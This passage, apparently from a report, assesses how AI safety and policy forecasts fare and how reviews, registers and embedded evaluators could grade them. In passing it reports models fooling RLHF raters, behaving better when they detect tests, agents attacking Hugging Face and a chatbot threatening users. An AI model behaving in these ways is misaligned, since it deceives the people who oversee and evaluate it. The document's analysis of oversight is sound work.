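Interpretability research tries to find out how a model works internally. It could help with safety by revealing a tendency to deceive that does not show in the model's answers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that, on its current course, the field would have a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years.

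Amodei had some recent successes to draw on. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) in one medium-sized model. They had also traced some of the steps a model takes from a question to an answer. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

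Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that, over the past year, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic was using monitors based on such tools. The team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

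The 2027 goal had therefore not been met by early December 2026, but "by 2027" is ambiguous. Less than a month remained if Amodei meant the start of the year, and more than a year if he meant the end. "Most model problems" is also vague, because nobody has a full list of a model's problems to compare with the ones detected.

It is sometimes easy to read too much into the change of priorities. A team can give up on full understanding and still work on detection, and the new work on monitoring could bring the goal closer. Lindsey also gave reasons unrelated to failure. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a less useful warning. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems, and the team was helping to find out why.

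Still, the move away from full understanding is some evidence of earlier over-optimism, especially because a rival had made it first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) wrote that his team at Google DeepMind had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer models in favour of work it could test on current ones. It did so partly because, in one case, a simple method had worked better than complex ones. One company's salesmanship is unlikely to explain why two competing teams hit the same difficulty.

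Amodei had an interest in persuading his readers. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, and he wanted more researchers in the field and tighter limits on chip exports to China. But he was open about these aims, and he warned that the work might not be finished in time. He thought AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so his goal may reflect when he would need the tools more than how long they would take to build.

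It would also be unfair to grade the goal as though it were Amodei's forecast. His bet on the "MRI" runs until some time between 2030 and 2035, and the evidence is still changing. In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published results suggesting that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Amodei had described most of them as a jumble of unrelated concepts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, found the work impressive but pointed out that nobody outside the big companies knows whether it applies to those companies' models.

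Anthropic met a different safety target early. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. The goal covered only its filters for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had "moderate confidence" of meeting its deadline of 1 January 2027, and it finished on 6 October. It had used about 72% of the time. Anthropic graded itself, but this target had a clear comparison, a period of less than a year and an existing technical plan. Amodei's goal had none of these, so the difference between the two outcomes may reflect the kind of task more than the company's general optimism.

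### Responses to the measure

A forecast can be accurate for conditions when a measure is adopted and go wrong as people respond to it. Attackers look for ways around a safeguard, companies look for cheap ways to comply, and rivals may take business from a company that holds back.

Adaptation can make a measure look better or worse. Attackers reduce its benefits when they adapt, but companies reduce its costs, as the cattle farmers in the previous section did. If adaptation were the main source of error, proponents would tend to overestimate benefits and opponents would tend to overestimate costs.

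A measure affected by the winner's curse falls short of its forecast from the start, whereas one that people learn to evade works at first and then becomes less effective. Telling the two apart requires assessing a measure's effect several times over time, and most of the AI measures have been assessed only once or twice.

People and models sometimes work around safety measures. The Brown University students built their copy of GPT-2 partly to test OpenAI's strategy of withholding it. Outsiders published versions of Llama 2 without its safeguards within two days, so evasion can be almost immediate. Similarly, a model trained with RLHF can learn to fool its raters.

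Other cases only look like adaptation to a measure. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, far too soon to have developed it in response. Small models that outperform large ones weaken compute thresholds, but developers wanted cheaper models anyway. In both cases, proponents may have misjudged a trend that their measure did not cause.

Forecasts can also err by overlooking how politicians will respond. *Powerless Predictions*, a 2025 essay on AI policy, argues that the safety advocates of 2023 and 2024 paid too little attention to where events were heading. It says they did not expect AI's growing economic value to turn governments against safety summits, or their own closeness to one political side to contribute to the repeal of Biden's order. It also says they exaggerated near-term harms because they overlooked how much reason companies had to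 make their models reasonably hard to misuse. These are one critic's judgements, not based on a count of forecasts, and it is easier to call a repeal predictable once it has happened. But it is plausible that advocates forecast the technology carefully while assuming that politics will stay the same.

### Warnings that people heed

If a government acts on a forecast of disaster and prevents the disaster, the forecast will look too pessimistic even if it was right about what would have happened otherwise.

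Suppose forecasters issue 100 warnings, each giving a 20% chance of harm if nobody acts. Governments act on half of them and cut the risk in those cases to 5%. The expected number of harms is then 50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.05, or 12.5. A grader who compares that with the 20 harms the warnings implied will conclude that the forecasters exaggerated by 60%, even though every forecast was right. The fair test looks only at the 50 warnings that governments ignored, where about ten harms should occur, provided the ignored warnings were not the less believable ones.

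This explanation applies to forecasts of harm, not to forecasts of a measure's effect. If the disaster did not happen because the measure worked, the measure's proponents were right about its effect. Using a heeded warning to excuse a failed measure confuses the two kinds of forecast.

GPT-2 offers a partial test. OpenAI's warning might explain why little misuse occurred while the company withheld the full model. In Clark's judgement, the misuses mostly came much later, which withholding cannot explain, though the warning may have made people more alert. Similarly, filters do not explain why the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial gained little measurable help from the models, because the filters were off.

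Warnings can also help cause what they predict, which would make them look more accurate than they deserve to. *Powerless Predictions* mentions the suspicion that forecasts of rapid AI progress help bring it about by drawing attention and effort to it.

### Forecasting from one's own circle

People often imagine that others have the same skills, money and interests as they do. Clark says OpenAI did this in 2019, when it imagined GPT-2 being used by an "evil OpenAI" rather than by ordinary people.

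This habit can produce errors in either direction. It leads unusually skilled forecasters to overestimate what strangers can do, as the virologists did with beginners in the laboratory. It also leads forecasters to underestimate strangers whose goals they don't share. OpenAI's list of misuses left out people who would fill the internet with low-grade text for money, perhaps because nobody on the team would have wanted to do that. In the nudge study, the direction of the error also depended on which kind of trial the forecaster knew.

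Forecasts can err in one direction when the proponents of a measure have similar jobs and read the same things, because they will tend to make the same mistake. Averaging their forecasts removes the errors that differ from person to person but leaves the shared one, so asking a hundred of them will not help much more than asking ten. Comparing forecasts from people with different backgrounds is a good way to check for this problem. If virologists, engineers and police officers all expect too much of a safeguard, a shared background is unlikely to be the cause.

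### Reasons to doubt a general lean

Several proponents were cautious, and some foresaw what would go wrong. Christiano foresaw the problem with work that people cannot judge, and Heim and Koessler foresaw that thresholds would need updating. Anyone who relied on the forecasts that AI would match top virologists years later than it did would, if anything, have undervalued early safeguards.

Opponents of regulation make forecasts too. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Scott Wiener, the sponsor of California's SB 1047, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, so nobody can check that forecast. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires less of companies, so any that stay in California under it might still have left under SB 1047.

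A forecast that SB 53 itself would drive companies away would be easier to check. Its strictest duties apply only to high-revenue companies, so a grader could check whether those companies shifted more of their hiring out of California after January 2026 than smaller AI companies did. Counting departures would not be enough, because companies also leave over taxes and housing costs.

The best example of an opponents' forecast with a known outcome is still industry's estimate for sulphur dioxide, which was ten times the later price of permits. An error on one side does not make the other side right, because opponents could exaggerate a rule's costs while proponents exaggerate its benefits.

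The larger problem is how people choose the cases. Suppose half of all measures do worse than forecast and half do better. If somebody picked five at random, the chance that all five had done worse would be about 3%, so that result would look like good evidence that forecasts tend to be too optimistic. But failures make better stories, and if a disappointment is three times as likely to become famous as a success, three-quarters of famous measures will be disappointments. The chance that five famous measures all disappointed is then about 24%.

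A fair sample would have to be much larger than the few measures people remember. If 70% of forecasts were too hopeful, a researcher would need about 50 independent, gradable ones to have a good chance of distinguishing that from an even split. The five kinds of AI measure have far fewer, and their forecasts are not independent, because some people and companies made several of them.

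## Review processes that could catch and correct the errors

Few proponents of AI safety and policy measures have written down forecasts precise enough to grade, and hardly any have planned how to check the results. Other fields have ways of doing this. In 2026, AI companies began to let outside evaluators work in their offices and publish their findings.

### Recording forecasts before adoption

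DellaVigna and Vivalt took their forecasts from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that stores every prediction before the results are known, so nobody can quietly revise a forecast or forget a bad one.

Medicine offers some evidence that this kind of record matters. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. The size of the drop suggests that some earlier teams chose their main outcome after seeing the data, although other things changed over the same years, including the standard care that new treatments were compared with.

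A register would have helped in the dispute over RLHF's commercial effect, where Christiano and Habryka had only their memories of what Christiano had expected. It would have shown what he forecast, though not what would have happened without RLHF. A register could also have required Anthropic to name a test when it estimated how soon a rival would match Mythos Preview.

A company can make its forecasting look better than it is by entering many forecasts in a register and publicising only the ones that come true. Publishing every entry addresses this. A company can also enter only easy forecasts, so it helps to ask outsiders to forecast the same outcomes. If nearly all of them are also 95% sure, the company deserves little credit for being right.

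### Simulating a policy

Language models can also forecast a policy's effects. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) started with short stories about harms from AI in the media, set in the United States about five years ahead. Members of the public had suggested 31 ways to reduce one of these harms, political manipulation, such as having news publishers disclose any use of AI. These can be combined in 2³¹ ways, or just over 2 billion, too many to test one by one.

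For each combination it tries, the method has a language model rewrite the stories as if those policies were in force. A model tuned to match the public's ratings then scores the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. The combination's overall score is:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. Harm reduction is a weighted sum of the drop in the severity rating (65%) and the drop in the rating for the number of people affected (35%). If severity falls from 4 to 3 and the number affected from 4 to 3.5, the harm reduction is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.83. A genetic algorithm, a type of search program, keeps the combinations that score well, mixes and alters them, and repeats.

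The search chose only a few cheap and popular policies when all the weights were equal, but many policies when harm reduction had the most weight. The results therefore depend heavily on the weights, and Barnett and colleagues present them as a starting point for discussion.

The method measures how much less harmful a story seems, which may have little to do with what a policy would achieve. If the model writes a story in which everyone obeys a law, the law will score well. A simulation like this would probably not have shown that Biden's order would last 15 months. It might have improved OpenAI's list of GPT-2 misuses, because members of the public could have thought of people who would flood the internet with text to make money.

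Barnett and colleagues cite research in which language models sometimes predicted the effects of experiments better than human forecasters did. Registering the simulated forecasts and scoring them like human forecasts would test whether this also holds for policy. Old experiments would provide a weaker test because their results may be in a model's training data.

### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

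Since 1980, Congress has required American agencies to review, within ten years, rules that have a large effect on small businesses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined nine agencies in 2007 and counted more than 1,300 reviews over about six years. Mandatory reviews usually led to no change, while voluntary ones led to action more often.

President Obama ordered a wider review of existing rules in 2011. By the time of a 2014 GAO audit, more than 90% of 246 completed reviews had led agencies to revise, clarify or remove regulatory text. But agencies had largely picked the rules themselves, and they may have picked ones they already wanted to change. Neither audit shows how often an agency compared a rule's results with its original forecast. In 2007 the GAO recommended that agencies decide how to measure a rule's performance while they are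 still writing it, because the data are often missing later.

A sunset clause goes further and makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The 1994 American ban on some semi-automatic weapons had a sunset clause and required a study within 30 months. The study came too early to find a clear effect, partly because people could keep the weapons and magazines they already owned. Researchers concluded in a 2004 follow-up that the effect of renewing the ban might be too small to measure reliably, and Congress let the ban lapse that September. A sunset clause forces a decision, but it can't ensure that useful evidence will exist by then. It also favors a law's opponents, who can win by blocking a vote.

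The EU's AI Act has review dates but no general sunset clause. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to evaluate the AI Office, which supervises the largest models, by 2 August 2028, and to report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. It is too early to tell whether the Commission will meet these dates. It missed an earlier deadline when the Code of Practice, due by 2 May 2025, came out on 10 July.

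Each year, the Commission must also check the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses and send its findings to the European Parliament and the member states. This check does not cover the compute threshold. The Commission can change the threshold at any time, but the first full report will come too late to prompt it to do so promptly. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, by August 2029 they will be about 600 times as large as when the duties began in August 2025.

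### Planned rollouts

A government or company can learn much more from a measure if it introduces the measure in stages and chooses the order at random. In 1997 Mexico began paying poor families who sent their children to school. Researchers randomly assigned 320 villages to start in 1998 and 186 to wait about a year and a half longer. Because the assignment was random, they could attribute the difference in school attendance between the two groups to the payments. The programme continued after a change of government in 2000, and its supporters often attribute this partly to the evaluation.

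*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model, with 94% accuracy in each. One hospital introduced the model in a random order and recorded each time a doctor overruled it. The other let doctors use it whenever they liked. Only the first hospital can tell whether the model improved on what doctors did before, because the second lacks the data for that comparison and cannot recover it later.

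Project Glasswing was closer to the second hospital. Mosk could study it only because Anthropic's terms happened to exclude Chinese firms. Anthropic had a better opportunity on 2 June, when it gave access to about 150 more organisations. It could have chosen half of the software makers among them at random to start in June and let the rest start in September. Comparing the number of flaws each group published over the summer would have been fairer than comparing American firms with Chinese ones.

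A lottery would have left some organisations with weaker protection for three months. That is a serious objection if the company could have given everyone access in June. But new programmes often can't take everyone at once, and then a lottery is no slower than any other way of choosing who goes first.

### Incident reports

Incident reporting can reveal side effects that nobody forecast. In August 1998 American regulators licensed a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Trials with about 10,000 vaccinated infants had not shown a clear link to a dangerous bowel blockage. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the blockage in vaccinated infants, and health officials recommended suspending the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. The reports did not prove that the vaccine caused the blockages, but they prompted studies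 with comparison groups, which found that it did.

AI has no equivalent review process with a long record. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Such a report could have settled whether Microsoft trained the chatbot without RLHF, a question central to Habryka's case that RLHF mattered commercially.

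Under California's SB 53, large developers usually have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. These summaries will help show which kinds of incident are common but will be of little use for grading a single company's forecast.

Counts of reports are also easy to misread, because the share of incidents that companies report can change. Suppose 100 incidents happen in a law's first year and companies report 20% of them, then 50 happen in the second year and companies report 60%. Reports rise from 20 to 30, so the law appears to have failed even though incidents have halved. Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting systems for AI because no safety policy can prevent every harm. They are right, but a grader would also need an estimate of how many incidents go unreported, perhaps from inspections of a few companies chosen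 at random.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have usually tested AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from more access, but its argument fits OpenAI's admission that it had not been monitoring all training and testing.

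In September 2026 Anthropic promised a team of outsiders access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same at his company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and share their conclusions. The first team came from METR.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI had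 caused about 80% of the speed-up.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted material.

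Redactions mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November work covered how Anthropic improves its models, which is commercially valuable to its rivals. Deeper access may therefore produce better-informed conclusions that outsiders are less able to check.

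There is some evidence that these reviews correct companies' claims. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence. It judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

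Access may also have corrected outsiders' forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These were forecasts of AI progress, and so far no embedded team has graded a forecast of a safety measure's effects.

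### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of its findings. The other two organisations have set out their terms in more detail.

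| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal data, about fifteen interviews and a private version of a risk report | Anthropic can redact anything non-public |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
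| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

Another of Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. All three evaluators in the table may explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential.

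So far, the access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The programme may still grow into what Altman described.

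An embedded evaluator could have checked whether OpenAI's superalignment team was getting the computing power it had been promised. With the company's usage records, the evaluator could have published one percentage every few months, revealing few secrets. Under Apollo's terms, the team's complaints would not have been enough unless OpenAI confirmed them, so the evaluator would have needed access to the records.

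### How much evidence to demand first

Most of these processes produce evidence only after a measure is in place. In a 2024 article quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy" to address them. They called for research on marginal risk and a plan for which policies would suit which circumstances. In 2025, Bommasani and 19 co-authors developed the argument in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, and added that policy should itself speed up the production of evidence.

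In reply to the 2024 version, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that setting too high a standard for evidence can prevent that evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish it. Some harms are hard to measure, and others come without warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Even if every flight had carried a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39%.

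They also note that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. Five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article, including a Meta vice president, had links to companies, and the article did not disclose those links. The omission was serious, but it does not make the article's argument wrong. Tobacco is also a one-sided example, because people remember warnings that proved right better than false alarms.

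Bommasani and colleagues took a middle position in their 2025 report for California. They accepted simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as evidence, because people can know that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. They also warned that early choices are hard to undo. In 1988 a student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of computers on the internet within a day, and many of the underlying weaknesses remained for decades. This is a reason to act early, but a badly designed law can be just as hard to undo.

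Suppose a rule would cost 10 units a year for five years. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule would prevent 40 units of harm a year. Its expected value over five years is 5 × (0.2 × 40 − 10), or −10, so a government that could never revise its decision should reject it.

Now suppose that evidence at the end of the first year shows whether the danger is real, and the government keeps the rule only if it is.

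| Choice in the first year | First year | Later years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, and the evidence arrives anyway | 0 | 0.2 × 4 × 30 = 24 | 24 |
| Adopt the rule, which produces the evidence | −2 | 24 | 22 |
| Require only disclosure, at a cost of 1, which also produces the evidence | −1 | 24 | 23 |
| Wait, and no evidence arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the best option if the evidence will arrive without regulation and the worst if it won't. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether it will, and the record of AI companies better supports Casper and his co-authors. The example also shows why both sides support disclosure rules, which impose little burden and produce the evidence in either case. The example assumes that governments repeal rules that turn out to be unnecessary and that one year of harm is bearable. Anyone who thinks the first disaster could be irreversible has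 a reason to act sooner than the table implies.

After looking back on GPT-2, Clark came to prefer a small number of measures that would be good in every future. Recorded forecasts and incident reports fit that description well, since they are useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. But they only produce information, and if the danger is large, someone still has to decide in advance how to respond to that information.

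### A one-page record for a compute threshold

The record below is an invented example of what the Commission could have written about the European threshold on 1 August 2024, the day the AI Act came into force.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Nearly all models that could give a beginner serious help with a biological attack or cyberattack used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training |
| Number | Of 20 strong models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, no more than one reaches the danger level on a named set of tests |
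| Date | 1 August 2025, then every six months |
| Data source | Developers' compute figures, or outside estimates where they give none; tests run by the AI Office |
| Comparison | The same tests on 20 models above the threshold |
| Assumption | Post-training uses less than a quarter as much compute as the main run |
| Trigger for revision | Two or more models below the threshold reach the danger level: lower it or add another criterion. No model above it does: consider raising it. The assumption fails: change how developers count compute |
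| Grader | A body that did not propose the threshold |

The triggers matter most because they bind the Commission before it knows the results. A regulator that sets the standard afterwards can always find a reason to leave a rule unchanged. Srivastava and Sah similarly want organisations to decide in advance how much confidence a decision requires.

If a fifth of the models just below the threshold were dangerous, a random sample of 20 would contain at least two of them 93% of the time, but if only one in twenty were dangerous, that would fall to 26%. This record could therefore reveal a badly placed threshold, but it would often miss a few dangerous models among many harmless ones.

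By the first grading date, the sample could have included DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, two of the capable models that the threshold missed. Within two months, OpenAI's reasoning models would have cast doubt on the assumption about post-training. The Commission might still have kept 10²⁵, but in 2025 it would have had to explain why. The record would not show whether the law made disasters less likely, which no five-year test could show.

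### Costs and ways to cheat

An official could write such a record in a few days, but testing 40 models twice a year is a lot of work for an evaluation unit that had 36 people in August 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, plus the time of Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although the companies supply the computing. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

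Those under review can influence the result in several ways. A proponent can choose a number that is easy to meet, and an agency can review only the rules it already wants to change. A developer can stop a training run just below a threshold. Models can often detect a test and may behave better during it than in use.

Companies also have a lot of control over embedded evaluators. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR itself has disclosed those ties. Its critical reviews show that it is willing to contradict Anthropic, but Gyges is right that it can do these reviews only as long as Anthropic keeps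 inviting it.

Money also creates conflicts of interest. Accenture makes part of its money by helping businesses use AI, so it has an interest in the models being safe enough to sell. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it an assessor. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is evidence of its independence, but an evaluator that hopes for a later offer might soften its findings.

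A government could remove some of these conflicts by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the companies. It could also require an unredacted copy of each report. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's managers but not of OpenAI. If a regulator also received them, it could check whether the redactions had hidden anything the public needed to know, and the company could still protect its secrets from rivals.
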